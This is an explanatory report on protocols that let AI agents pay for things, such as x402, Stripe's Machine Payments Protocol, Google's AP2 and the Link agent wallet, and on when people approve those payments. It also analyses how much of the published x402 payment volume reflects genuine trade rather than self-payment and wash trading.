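Suppose an agent is using another company's language model to translate a contract. It sends the text to the model's API, the interface that lets one program use another, and gets back a 402 reply with a price and the accepted ways to pay. If Stripe is one of them, the agent can pay with a shared payment token. The token stands in for the customer's saved card or bank account and can carry limits on the amount, currency and seller. Nous Research, which makes an agent called Hermes, tells it not to use a card number here, because an API has no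 checkout form to type it into. The seller charges the token and the API returns the translation.

MPP also has sessions for steady use, such as paying for a model's output by the word. The buyer sets money aside at the start, and the agent's software signs for the running total as the words arrive. The seller collects the final amount at the end, so a thousand small charges need only one settlement.

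When a person approves a payment depends on where the money comes from. If the agent gets its token from Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, the customer approves that purchase. If a company has given the agent a funded stablecoin wallet, a person already approved the spending by funding the wallet, as with x402.

### Google's AP2

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a way to prove what a buyer agreed to. It covers cards, bank transfers and stablecoins. Its main tool is the mandate, a signed digital document that records what the buyer or the shop has committed to. The signature makes any later change detectable.

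In the simpler case, the buyer is present. She asks an agent for white running shoes, and it finds a pair and adds them to a cart. The shop signs the cart, committing to the items and the price. She reviews the signed cart, called a "cart mandate", on her phone and approves it with her own signature, which ties the payment to that exact cart. This is full human approval, since she has seen the item, the shop and the price.

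In the other case, the buyer is absent. For example, he might want two concert tickets for up to $100 each that go on sale at 3 a.m. Before going to bed, he signs an "intent mandate" that describes the tickets, the price limit and an expiry time. When the sale opens, the agent can fill a cart and pay without waking him, provided the cart fits the mandate. If the shop isn't sure the cart fits, it can require his approval first. Otherwise the purchase is delegated, but much more narrowly than if the agent could spend $20 on anything.

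AP2 also has a "payment mandate", which goes to the card network and the buyer's bank. It indicates that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present. This information would be nearly ideal for counting unsupervised purchases, and an x402 authorization has no equivalent. But banks and card networks hold these records and have no obligation to publish them.

AP2 leaves more room for negotiation than x402 does, because a shop can also use an agent. In one of Google's launch examples, a buyer's agent tells a bicycle shop's agent about an upcoming trip, and the shop's agent offers a bicycle, a helmet and a travel rack together at 15% off. The buyer may then approve the bundle personally. If the buyer had instead signed an intent mandate in advance and left the purchase to the agent, and the shop had let its own agent choose the discount, this would be an agent-to-agent transaction.

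### Buying inside a chat

OpenAI and Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol to let shoppers buy things without leaving the conversation. OpenAI first used it for Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, which opened in September 2025 with US sellers on the online marketplace Etsy.

A shopper asks ChatGPT for a ceramic mug under $40 and picks one of the results. ChatGPT sends the choice to the seller's system, which returns the price, tax and delivery options. The shopper checks the total, chooses how to pay and confirms. ChatGPT then passes the seller a shared payment token that works only for that seller and up to that total. The seller accepts the order, charges the token and ships the mug. It remains responsible for the sale, as it would on its own website.

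The agent searches and fills in forms, but a person makes the decision, and the seller's system sets the price. Paying in instalments involves the shopper even more. Someone who pays through the lender Affirm goes through an eligibility check and picks a repayment plan before completing the purchase, according to The Paypers' *Affirm expands Stripe partnership for agentic commerce payments*.

### The Visa and Mastercard schemes

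The card networks have mostly adapted the cards people already have. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay can each replace a card number with a token meant for an agent. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* offers these tokens alongside single-use cards. Customers can approve a purchase when it happens or set limits in advance. Mastercard also has Agent Pay for Machines, for payments between programs.

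Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies agents but doesn't move money. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell it from an unknown bot. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International have since announced a partnership to verify agents before they can pay, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026). A system like this could record which payments came from agents and whose agents they were, evidence that x402 lacks, but again only the companies involved would have it.

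The card networks may not end up controlling how consumers' agents pay. Yang reported in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* (October 2026) that Stripe had taken a leading position as shopping assistants gained users.

### Link, the wallet that asks first

Stripe added an agent wallet to Link in April 2026. The agent can pay with an ordinary card number, so the wallet works with shops that don't support any of these protocols. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* gives the example of a $35 book.

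1. The agent finds the book and sends Link a spend request with the amount, the seller and an explanation of at least 100 characters.
2. Link notifies the customer, who reads the explanation and approves or declines.
3. If the customer approves, Link issues a card number that works once, and the agent types it into the shop's checkout form. The agent never gets the customer's real card number.
4. If delivery or tax takes the total above the approved amount, the agent has to request approval again.

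Customers have 30 minutes to respond, though one answer on Link's help pages gives the limit as 10. They must approve with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey, not a password. Link says this ensures that only a human can approve. It also warns that customers approve only an amount, and that they are responsible even if the agent buys a different product from the one it showed them.

Assistants from other companies follow the same rule. Meta's personal agent Muse shows the total in the chat and the user approves it there, according to Stripe. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an app for small businesses, can order whiteboard markers or a team lunch, but The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* notes that the owner must approve each purchase.

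In Stripe's launch post, *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill said that the person had to review every request "today", but that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without asking. In mid-October, Exame found that each purchase still needed approval and that Link listed budgets agents could spend without approval as a future feature.

Two weak signs suggest that this may have changed since. In early December, Link's product page, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, still had the line "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". But the line was already there in April, when Stripe said every request needed review, so it is at least as likely to describe a plan as an existing feature. BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins* also reported that selected US users could now deposit money for purchases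 by a shopping agent called Instinct. Stripe converts the deposit to USDC, and the shop receives a card payment. A deposit would make it easy to drop approval for individual purchases, but BTC-ECHO didn't report that Stripe had done so.

However, Link's help pages and Stripe's developer guide, *Link Agent Wallet*, still listed approval of each purchase as a requirement in late November. The rule had probably not changed for most users by the start of December 2026, though a trial with a few of them is quite possible.

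Businesses already have more freedom. A company can use Stripe to give each agent its own card, with limits on how much it can spend and at what kinds of shop. The company can also let an agent pay bills from its account and choose which payments need a person's approval, according to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents*. One early customer is Kubrio, a children's media platform whose founder is its only employee and runs it with AI agents. He plans to have an agent pay contractors and creators, but intends to approve every payment himself. In Critch's scenario, boards stop checking because checking slows them down, and a founder with no staff probably feels that pressure about as much as anyone.

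### The designs side by side

The last column of the table shows whether the design itself lets the two sides agree on a price, not whether they could agree on one elsewhere beforehand.

| Design | Who the seller is | When a person approves | What record remains | Can the price be negotiated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Usually an API, data service or website | When funding the wallet and giving the agent access; approval of each payment is optional | Public: two wallet addresses, amount and time | No; the seller sets a price or charges for use up to a maximum |
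| Machine Payments Protocol | An API, including language models | Per purchase with a Link token; in advance with a funded wallet | Public for stablecoins; private at Stripe and the seller for cards | No; the seller sets the price |
| AP2, buyer present | A shop, possibly with its own agent | On seeing the final cart | Private: signed cart and payment mandates | Yes, until the shop signs the cart |
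| AP2, buyer absent | The same | In advance, by signing limits and conditions | Private: signed intent, plus a note to the bank that the buyer was absent | Yes, within the buyer's limits |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | An ordinary online shop | In the chat, on seeing the total | Private: the shop's order and the payment record | No |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | Any shop that takes the card and admits the agent | Per purchase, or in advance through limits | Private: a card record that can identify the agent's token | No |
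| Link wallet for agents | Most online shops | Per purchase, by fingerprint, face or passkey | Private: spend request, approval and card payment | No |

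## Reported volumes on agent payment networks

Because x402 payments settle on public blockchains, anyone can add them up, and several analytics firms do. Card networks and shops keep their records private, so most published totals for agent payments cover only x402. For the same 30 days in early 2026, the highest of these totals was 15 times the lowest.

### Three counts from March 2026

In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine compared three figures for payment volume over those 30 days. Bloomberg had reported $24 million, a figure from the protocol's own website, x402.org. The blockchain analytics firm Allium recorded about $3 million. Artemis, another analytics firm, got $1.6 million after removing payments that looked like wash trading. Levine preferred the lowest figure, even though he is a partner at a16z crypto, an investment fund that would presumably benefit from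 a higher one.

Most of the activity involved tools for software developers. Firecrawl charges one cent per query to collect the contents of web pages, and other companies sell browser sessions or generated images. Levine paid a total of $0.47 through x402 for Allium's data for his article.

Wash trading explains the drop from $3 million to $1.6 million, but not the much larger drop from $24 million to $3 million. The x402.org figure may not have been for March at all. In June the site still listed 72.41 million payments totaling $24.24 million for the latest 30 days, according to Particle News' *Coinbase's x402 tops 100 million transactions on Base*. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reported almost the same numbers for July.

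Payments in March were far too few to match the site's totals. Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often* puts them at under 1 million a week, or about 4 million in 30 days. The busiest week on record, in November 2025, had 20.1 million payments worth over $10 million, and a month near that level could have produced those totals. The counter probably stopped updating around the peak, and journalists kept quoting it as current.

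### How each firm recognises a payment

x402 payments look like other blockchain transfers, so each firm that counts them needs a rule for identifying them. Dune's *agentic payments*, the guide to one widely used dataset, describes a list of known addresses for facilitators, the services that submit x402 payments. Dune counts the payments these addresses submit on Base, Polygon and Solana, three blockchains with low fees, and adds new facilitators as they appear. The count misses payments from facilitators that aren't on the list yet.

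Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* counts much more broadly, including every USDC payment on five blockchains made with the kind of signed authorization that x402 uses. The total for August 2026 was 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion. But this kind of authorization is older than x402, and many other services use it. About 90% of the money was on Arbitrum, where nearly all of it passed through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains. Without that contract, the total falls to $317 million.

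Much of the remaining money had little to do with agents either. A trading venue on Polygon took in $87.4 million, and an ordinary shop checkout on Base collected about $7 million. A careless count of the raw records includes every payment twice, because the USDC contract forwards each call to a second contract.

A list of addresses has the opposite weakness, because it can miss payments. Bitquery found that the one address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator settled no payments on Base during the period it studied. Twenty wallets, all funded from the same source, submitted nine out of ten x402 payments on Base, and Bitquery couldn't identify their owner.

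### What the Artemis filter removes

Artemis looks for wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or pass the same money in a circle. It keeps the full rules secret so that people can't design payments to evade them. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reported that Artemis's filter rejected an average of 63.94% of x402 transactions between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, and 90.21% on the worst day.

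Artemis has repeatedly changed its adjustment rules, which outsiders can't see or check. This may be why its adjusted payment counts are inconsistent. The monthly series in CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* peaks at 4.85 million payments. Twelve months at that level would total 58 million, yet Visa, using Artemis data, reported 109.6 million from x402's launch in May 2025 to 21 April 2026. Visa's dollar total, $15.0 million, is easier to reconcile with the monthly series, which peaked at $5.15 million. The adjusted dollar totals are therefore safer to use than the adjusted counts.

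The filter can let through large numbers of near-identical payments from a few wallets, as it did on Polygon. Artemis classed about 3.6 million x402 payments as real in the last two weeks of January 2026, some 2.2 million of them on Polygon. Four Pillars found in Polygon's records that 30 new wallets had made about 1.93 million payments, nearly all of exactly one cent and all but a few to the same address. The address belonged to AIsa, a platform where agents pay for data collected from X and similar sites. Activity in all 30 wallets fell sharply on 1 February.

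One small group of wallets made roughly half of the payments that Artemis accepted as real in those two weeks, spending about $19,300. The wallets may have belonged to agents that were collecting data, or to someone trying to inflate the numbers. Four Pillars could not tell which, because scheduled data collection produces payments as regular as fake ones.

TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for investigators and banks, publishes its screening rules. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counted $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon between May 2025 and early September 2026. He then removed wallets that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers, which left $25.62 million. The last rule also removes honest small sellers, such as a new service with nine paying customers. Payments that pass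 these screens don't necessarily come from agents, and Hodge attributed at most 7.5% of the remaining money to them.

Visa's total and Hodge's are closer than they look because Hodge's covers four and a half more months. At the rate of about $1.2 million a month that Artemis found in May 2026, Visa's $15.0 million would have grown to about $20 million by early September. Under two quite different filters, x402's volume over its first 16 months therefore comes to between $20 million and $26 million.

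### From the PING token to one-cent payments

x402 had carried only about 1,500 payments on Base by mid-2025, according to figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis in wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. In the week of 14 to 20 October it carried nearly 500,000, which Cryptonews' *Das x402 AI-Zahlungsprotokoll von Coinbase erlebt einen 10.000%igen Anstieg der Aktivität* gives as a rise of 10,780% in a month.

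Part of the surge came from PING, a memecoin (a token with no business behind it, bought mainly for speculation). Buyers created new PING tokens by paying through x402. If a speculator made 100 payments of $1 each, the ledger would show 100 purchases and $100 of sales, the same as if an agent had bought 100 research reports. The PING payments involved real money and could have passed a wash-trading filter, but the buyers wanted a token they could resell.

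Other developers quickly launched their own tokens. Cryptonews reports that the price-tracking site CoinGecko created a category for "x402 tokens", whose combined market value rose 266% in a day to $180 million. The highest daily total of x402 payments at that point was $332,000.

Activity peaked in the last two months of 2025. The record week in November had over $10 million of payments before any filtering, about twice what Artemis accepted for the whole month. Adjusted payment counts peaked at 4.85 million in December and then fell sharply. Kim (2026), in *OKX Ventures Maps AI Agent Economy as x402 Transactions Crater 92%*, reports that payments fell from about 731,000 a day in December to 57,000 in March, based on figures from the investment arm of the crypto exchange OKX.

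OKX Ventures blamed the fall on the end of token speculation, a weaker crypto market and facilitators that had inflated their numbers to rise in Dune's rankings. It thought the payment infrastructure was in place, but that hardly any agents were making their own economic decisions and most still used ordinary subscriptions and access keys.

Kim's article also shows how easily a total can mislead. It gives x402's annualized volume as $600 million, but puts real volume at about $14,000 a day, or $5 million a year. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because it comes from Artemis, which is also the source of Levine's much higher figure of $1.6 million for 30 days, or about $53,000 a day.

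The number of payments recovered during 2026. In the Artemis series, it rose from roughly 230,000 in February to 2.89 million in May. Cryptopolitan's unfiltered count for the week of 17 August was 8.7 million, the highest of any week that year. Payments also spread to more blockchains. Base's share fell from 93% in the record week of November to 48% in August, when Solana handled 38%.

Some of the recovery came from payments to the Polygon address that the 30 wallets paid in January. Bitquery counted 5.7 million one-cent payments to that address in August, worth $57,115 in total. They made up nearly a third of all the payments Bitquery counted that month.

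The dollar value of payments didn't recover along with the number of payments. Between the record week in November and the week of 17 August, the number of payments fell by 57% and their value fell by 96%, to $367,950. The average payment fell from about 50 cents to 4 cents. In the Artemis series, the value in May was $1.19 million, 77% below the November peak. CryptoSlate reports an average payment of 52 cents in May, but its own totals work out to 41 cents.

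The number of payments and the total spent can easily diverge like this when the mix of purchases changes. If ten million one-cent data purchases replace a million $1 token purchases, the number of payments rises tenfold while spending falls by 90%. The new purchases may still be more useful, since a buyer who wants data has a reason to come back after speculation in the tokens ends.

By September 2026, Chainalysis had counted over 138 million x402 payments on Base, and BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* reports that more than 87% were for ten cents or less. Chainalysis also found some evidence that buyers come back. Of the wallets first funded in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6% received more money within 30 days, compared with 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* adds that these figures cover only wallets that made payments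 on at least two different days, which leaves out one-time experiments. The typical time between funding a wallet and its first x402 payment also fell, from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, so people now seem to set up wallets for a particular job. Refilling doesn't show that an agent is using the wallet, though, because wallets used by scripts need refilling too.

For the third quarter of 2026, Allium counted 68.3 million agent payments on blockchains worth $3.7 million, or about 5 cents each, according to COINTURK. That is about $1.2 million a month, close to what Artemis found in May.

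Allium also measures stablecoin payments of every kind, which reached about $72 billion in September, according to iProUP's *Pagos con stablecoins crecen 71% en octubre*. Three months of agent payments equalled about 0.005% of that amount. Agents look far more important by number of payments, averaging 23 million a month in the third quarter. Stablecoin payments of every kind totalled about 1.04 billion in the first nine months of the year, or 116 million a month.

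### The totals in one table

Most of the rows below cover x402 payments or payments that a firm treated as x402. One row covers only the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), and Allium's third-quarter figure covers agent payments on blockchains generally.

| Period | Blockchains | Payments | Dollars | Filter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record week, November 2025 | Mostly Base | 20.1 million | Just over $10 million | None stated | Cryptopolitan |
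| November 2025 | Not named | Not given | $5.15 million | Artemis | CryptoSlate |
| 30 days, reported in March 2026 | Not named | Not given | $24 million | None stated; counter probably out of date | x402.org, in Levine |
| The same 30 days | Not named | Not given | About $3 million | Wash trades still included | Allium, in Levine |
| The same 30 days | Not named | Not given | $1.6 million | Artemis | Levine |
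| May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Artemis; wash trades and tests removed | Visa |
| Mid-March to 21 April 2026, MPP only | Tempo | About 115,000 | About $25,000 | Artemis; wash trades and tests removed | Visa |
| May 2026 | Not named | 2.89 million | $1.19 million | Artemis | CryptoSlate |
| Week of 17 August 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon, Algorand | 8.7 million | $367,950 | None stated | Cryptopolitan |
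| August 2026 | Arbitrum, Base, Ethereum, Optimism, Polygon | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | None; includes other uses of the same signature | Bitquery |
| May 2025 to early September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | None; $25.62 million after TRM's screens | Hodge |
| May 2025 to September 2026 | Base | Over 138 million | Not given | None stated | Chainalysis, in BTC-ECHO |
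| July to September 2026 | Not named | 68.3 million | $3.7 million | Not stated | Allium, in COINTURK |

### The Machine Payments Protocol's first weeks

MPP started very small, despite Stripe's backing. It handled about $5,000 of stablecoin payments in its first week, according to *Bernstein Says Stablecoins Poised for AI Payment Boom*. Visa's total of $25,000 covers roughly the first five weeks, so weekly spending seems to have stayed about the same after launch. Spending was low even though more than 100 services were available on the first day, according to Dune.

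Visa describes the average payment on both x402 and MPP as a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out to an average of about 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for MPP. A typical payment could still be much smaller, because a few large payments can raise the average.

Blockchain records understate how much people use MPP. Each session appears as one settlement, which lowers the number of payments but not the dollar total, and card payments don't appear. Dune's dataset covers only payments that settle on Tempo, and Allium's third-quarter total, as reported, doesn't separate MPP from x402. The $25,000 is therefore good evidence that MPP started slowly in stablecoins, but it is little evidence of how MPP was doing by the end of the year.

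### Virtuals Protocol's $479 million

Virtuals Protocol is a crypto platform where people create agents and sell tokens linked to them. Kim reports that it had more than 18,000 agents by early 2026 and claimed over $479 million of "agentic GDP". The claimed amount is about 30 times Visa's adjusted total for x402.

One agent, Ethy AI, accounted for $218 million of the agentic GDP, or 45.5%, and the top three agents together accounted for 84.9%. All three carry out transactions for their users, and agentic GDP counts the money that passed through them rather than what they earned. The total almost certainly includes token trading.

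Suppose a user pays an agent a 0.5% fee to exchange $10,000 of one token for another. A measure based on money handled would credit the agent with producing $10,000, though it earned only $50. A country's GDP would include only the $50, just as it includes a stockbroker's commission but not the price of the shares. Excluding the top three agents leaves about $72 million, or roughly $4,000 for each of the others, and some of that may also be money they handled but didn't earn.

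Virtuals' own income came mainly from a 1% fee on trades in the agents' tokens, not from payments for the agents' services. That income fell from $1.02 million a day in January 2025 to $35,000 by late February. If all of that $35,000 came from the fee, people traded $3.5 million of agent tokens in a day, nearly as much as Allium counted in agent payments for the whole third quarter of 2026.

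## Who was paying whom in the x402 records

A payment counts as trade only if the payer and the recipient have different owners, and the totals published by analytics firms don't show whether they do. Researchers checked this for every x402 payment on Base during 280 days ending in June 2026, a total of 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. About 85% of the payments went from a wallet to itself or to another wallet in the same linked group.

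### Finding the payer and grouping the wallets

The blockchain records a facilitator as the sender of an x402 transaction, because the facilitator submits the payment and covers the transaction fee. To find the real payer, the researchers looked for the record that the USDC contract leaves whenever someone uses a signed authorization. This record contains the address of the wallet that signed. Other services use the same kind of authorization, so the researchers kept only payments that came through 129 addresses belonging to 30 known facilitators.

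One person can own thousands of wallets. But a new wallet is empty, so someone has to send it money before it can pay for anything, and that transfer is public too. If one wallet sends exactly $50 to each of 300 new wallets, and all 300 then pay the same seller and hardly anyone else, the 300 probably have one owner. The researchers grouped wallets that had a common funder of this kind, and wallets whose addresses came in a batch with the same custom ending. They did not treat exchanges and similar services as common funders, because these send money to many unrelated customers.

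Three operators account for more than half of the payments on Base. Before wallets are grouped by operator, it takes 112 wallets to reach that share, which makes the market look broader than it is. The facilitators' addresses also made it look as if there was more competition than there was. Nine of these addresses each handled between 3.24% and 3.26% of all payments. Separate companies would be unlikely to end up with such equal shares, so one company's software was almost certainly spreading its work evenly over its own addresses.

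### Fictitious, internal and unattributed payments

The researchers sorted every payment into one of three classes.

| Class | What the ledger establishes | Share of payments | Share of value | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and payee belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
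| Unattributed | The payment reached a wallet outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. They started on 13 November and stopped on 28 November, all within the same two seconds. They averaged about 1.8 million payments a day, or 12.6 million a week. x402's busiest week, with 20.1 million payments, was also in November, so the three wallets may well have made most of those payments.

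Self-payment also explains why fictitious payments make up over half of the value. A wallet holding $1 can add $1 million to the total by paying itself a million times. The other fictitious payments came from four closed groups, whose members paid $779,489 to each other and nothing to anyone else.

The largest internal group belongs to an operator called lnpay. One wallet put in $10,000 and supplied 337 others with $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main address, or 23% of all x402 payments on Base, and none to an outside seller. The main address received $415,765 and sent 98.34% of it back to the wallet that had funded them. lnpay's product page is titled "AIsa Payment Gateway", and AIsa is also the name of the platform that received the long run of one-cent payments on Polygon.

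Two other groups are nearly as lopsided. An operator that runs services under the names t54 and lucyos made 29.5 million payments, and 0.9% of them went to outsiders. Seventy percent of its paying wallets made their first payment on the same day. At ainalyst, four wallets made 8.9 million payments, and 1,139 of them went to outsiders.

An internal payment may still reflect a genuine request. For example, a company that holds its customers' money might record each request as a transfer between two of its own wallets, though that transfer still wouldn't be a deal between two owners. The researchers made no claim about what these operators intended or what business they do elsewhere.

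The grouping could also be wrong in places. If every group based only on shared funding were made up of unrelated customers, the combined fictitious and internal share would fall from 85% to 72%. Artemis's filter gives lower figures. Four Pillars reported an average of 64%, and Forkast cited an Artemis estimate of about half. The methods and periods differ, but none of these estimates leaves much more than half of the payments as possible trade.

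The researchers also tried to classify the unattributed payments by the payers' behaviour. Seven people looked at summaries of 500 payers' activity and labelled each payer organic, manufactured or unclear. Statistical models trained on those labels flagged 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This is weak evidence, because real agents also make tiny payments at regular intervals, so the labellers may have mistaken some of them for fakes. The researchers therefore left the result out of their totals.

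### Between $671 and $72,000 a day

The researchers estimated an upper limit on independent trade by removing only the payments that were certainly fictitious. This left $20.3 million, or about $72,000 a day, counting every internal payment as a real purchase by a real customer. Without the internal payments, the limit is $12.8 million, or about $46,000 a day.

The lower figure is the unattributed money that went to addresses listed in Coinbase's public catalogue of services that accept x402. It totals $187,861 over 280 days, or $671 a day, and the upper limit is 108 times as large.

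Even $671 a day could be an overestimate. A seller could withdraw money from an exchange to a new wallet and use it to buy from their own service, and the grouping would not link that wallet to the seller.

Further analysis of the same records wouldn't narrow the range much, because the ledger doesn't show who owns the addresses or whether sellers delivered anything. About $12.6 million of the unattributed money went to addresses outside the catalogue. Some of these addresses may belong to private services with paying customers and others to ordinary people, but the ledger doesn't show which.

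The lower figure can also leave out honest sellers because of how they collect their money. MoonPay, which handles cryptocurrency payments for merchants, sets up a separate deposit wallet for each payer and then forwards the money to the merchant, usually within two minutes. A shop with 50 customers would therefore appear on the ledger as 50 recipients with one customer each, and the address listed for the shop in a catalogue might not be among them.

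This also makes counts of sellers unreliable. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in the 30 days to early August, worth $639,049. They found 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, or about five sellers for every buyer, and described an active market with a broad base of sellers. But they didn't check whether any wallets shared an owner. Some of the surplus sellers could be deposit wallets, and others could be an operator's own wallets.

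The catalogue suggests that far fewer sellers have any business. Its 25,163 listings on Base used 811 different payment addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received anything and 249 had earned at least $10. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had received about $2,234 between them. When the researchers sent one simple request to each of the 910 websites involved, 52% replied with a price, although some of the others may work with a different kind of request.

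### Why payment counts are easy to inflate

An ordinary shop that inflates its sales figures has to pay card fees on the extra sales, but on x402 the facilitator pays the blockchain's fee. The researchers estimated these fees at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, or a quarter of a cent each. The operator only has to supply the money that circulates, and gets it back. In lnpay's case, $6,917 didn't return to the original wallet. If that was the operator's whole cost, each cent covered about 45 payments.

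High payment counts also bring rewards. The website x402scan ranks services by the number of payments they complete, and some crypto projects promote their tokens by citing how many payments they handle.

Companies that publish the counts often describe the payments as trade. Merit Systems, which runs x402scan, reported in *State of Agentic Commerce* (2026) that agents had made 13.5 million x402 payments in the 30 days to 1 July. Dune classifies every payment in its agent dataset as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence. The ledger does not support Merit's description of the payments as agentic commerce or Dune's description of them as commerce between businesses.

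Coinbase's facilitator, by far the largest on Base, began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, and the biggest lasting fall in the number of payments began the same day. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the fall was due to the end of free processing, because some of the large groups were also winding down that month.

The growth of late 2025 looks even worse when we count the payers. In October, 175,234 wallets made an average of 23 payments each. By December only 46,791 wallets were paying, but they averaged 920 payments each. In January the number of paying wallets fell to 14,581. Jin and colleagues counted 16,892 buyers in July using a slightly different method, so there is no sign that the number of payers had returned to its October level. Some of the recovery in 2026 also involved fewer wallets than the totals suggest. In June, payments jumped by nearly 400,000 a day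 because one wallet had started paying one other wallet.

The records also show few loyal customers, with 73% of all payers active on only one day. The wallets that stayed active longest belonged mainly to the fictitious and internal groups, whose owners had good reason to keep them running. Chainalysis's high refill rates exclude wallets that paid on only one day, so they may partly reflect operators topping up their own wallets.

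### Separate stars instead of a market

The researchers also drew the payments as a network, with one link from each payer to each wallet it had paid. The network has 536,690 wallets and 718,668 links. On Base it looks more like a collection of stars, each with one busy recipient in the middle and many payers around it, than a market where companies supply one another and many sellers are also buyers. The 20 largest stars contain 93% of the payments.

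Reciprocity measures how often a link has a matching link in the other direction. If *r* is the share of links with a match and *a* is the share of all possible links that exist, reciprocity is (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a*). It is 0 if matches are no more common than by chance, and 1 if every payer also receives money from every wallet it pays. With so many wallets and so few links, *a* is almost zero, so the measured value of 0.025 means about 2.5% of links had a match.

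A supply chain can have low reciprocity and still be a real economy. For example, a steelworks buys ore from a mine and sells steel to a robot factory, but the mine never pays the steelworks. Money moves from the factory through the steelworks to the mine. The researchers looked for payments that run through intermediaries like this and found very few.

The hubs shared almost no payers either. For each pair among the 40 busiest, the researchers divided the number of payers who paid both hubs by the number who paid at least one. The average was 0.0036, which for two hubs with 1,000 payers each would mean about seven in common. More than half of the pairs had none.

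An honest business could produce the same star shape, as the researchers pointed out. An electricity company takes small metered payments from thousands of households, buys nothing from them and shares few of them with the company in the next region. A weather service that sells forecasts to agents would have a similar pattern of payments. The star shape therefore doesn't establish that the payments are fake, but it is evidence against the idea that x402 sellers were supplying one another through x402 and moving towards closure. They may still have bought computing power and data from one another by card or invoice, since the network doesn't include those payments.

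Solana's records are less detailed but show a similar pattern. One wallet provided the first funds for 57% of the 227,133 payers, and one recipient received 65% of the payments. About 95% of payers sent at least 90% of their payments to one recipient.

### How much of the money came from agents

Two strangers can trade over x402 without an agent on either side. Hodge tried to estimate how much of the $25.62 million left after his screening involved agents, using a loose test and a strict one.

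Under the loose test, a payer counted as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. To pass the strict test, a payer also had to keep this up for months and either pay more than one seller or appear in ERC-8004, a public registry of agents. Payers that passed the loose test accounted for 7.5% of the money, or about $1.9 million over 16 months, while those that passed the strict test accounted for 0.6%, or about $150,000.

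Hodge also put agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Sixteen months at that rate would total $80,000 to $176,000, so the monthly figure seems to match the strict test. The loose test gives about $120,000 a month.

Both tests treat varying payment amounts as a sign of an agent, on the theory that an agent tries different services while a script keeps buying the same thing. Hodge acknowledged that this could miss many agents. For example, an agent that checks the same one-cent forecast every morning before it plans deliveries would count as a script. The tests could also mistake a script for an agent, since a script that pays for a metered service pays a different amount each time. The $1.9 million is therefore a reasonable high estimate but not a firm maximum.

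Few of these purchases can have had a price that varied with use, let alone one negotiated between two agents. In the Coinbase catalogue, 11 addresses offered x402's usage-based "upto" scheme, and their total income on Base, from every kind of payment, was $1,041. Sellers elsewhere may have earned more, and agents could have bargained before paying. But most of what Hodge attributed to agents was probably delegated purchases at prices a person had set.

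The timing of payments also helps indicate who made them. The Base study measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over 24 hours, with 0 for a payer equally active at every hour. Among wallets with at least 50 payments, the median was 0.79 for those that bought from services in the catalogue, compared with 0.12 in the internal groups and 0.08 in the fictitious ones. The payers most likely to be real customers thus followed something like a human daily schedule, as you would expect if people were giving agents tasks during the day or using ordinary apps. An agent that worked through the night on its own would be harder to tell from an operator's script.

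No one has combined the two approaches. The study of Base estimates how much money passed between different owners, and Hodge's study estimates how much came from agents. An agent-to-agent transaction has to meet both conditions, and an agent must also make the seller's decisions, so the total is probably well below either study's high estimate.

### The agent registry

ERC-8004, the registry in Hodge's strict test, has been running on Ethereum and similar blockchains since the end of January 2026. Each registered agent gets an identity token, which can link to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. Anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate it. Before paying a seller for the first time, an agent could in principle look up the seller's ratings.

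For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May. Roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations had a valid file that listed at least one service. The share was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no file. On BNB Smart Chain, most descriptions advertised trading, and 85% of the agents with a usable description used one of two stock texts.

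By early August the registry had grown to 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains, according to Jin and colleagues. Most of the increase was on BNB Smart Chain, where ratings were rare. Even registration counts differ between studies, however. Jin and colleagues counted 40,591 identities on Base, about 10,000 fewer than Xiong and colleagues had counted there in May.

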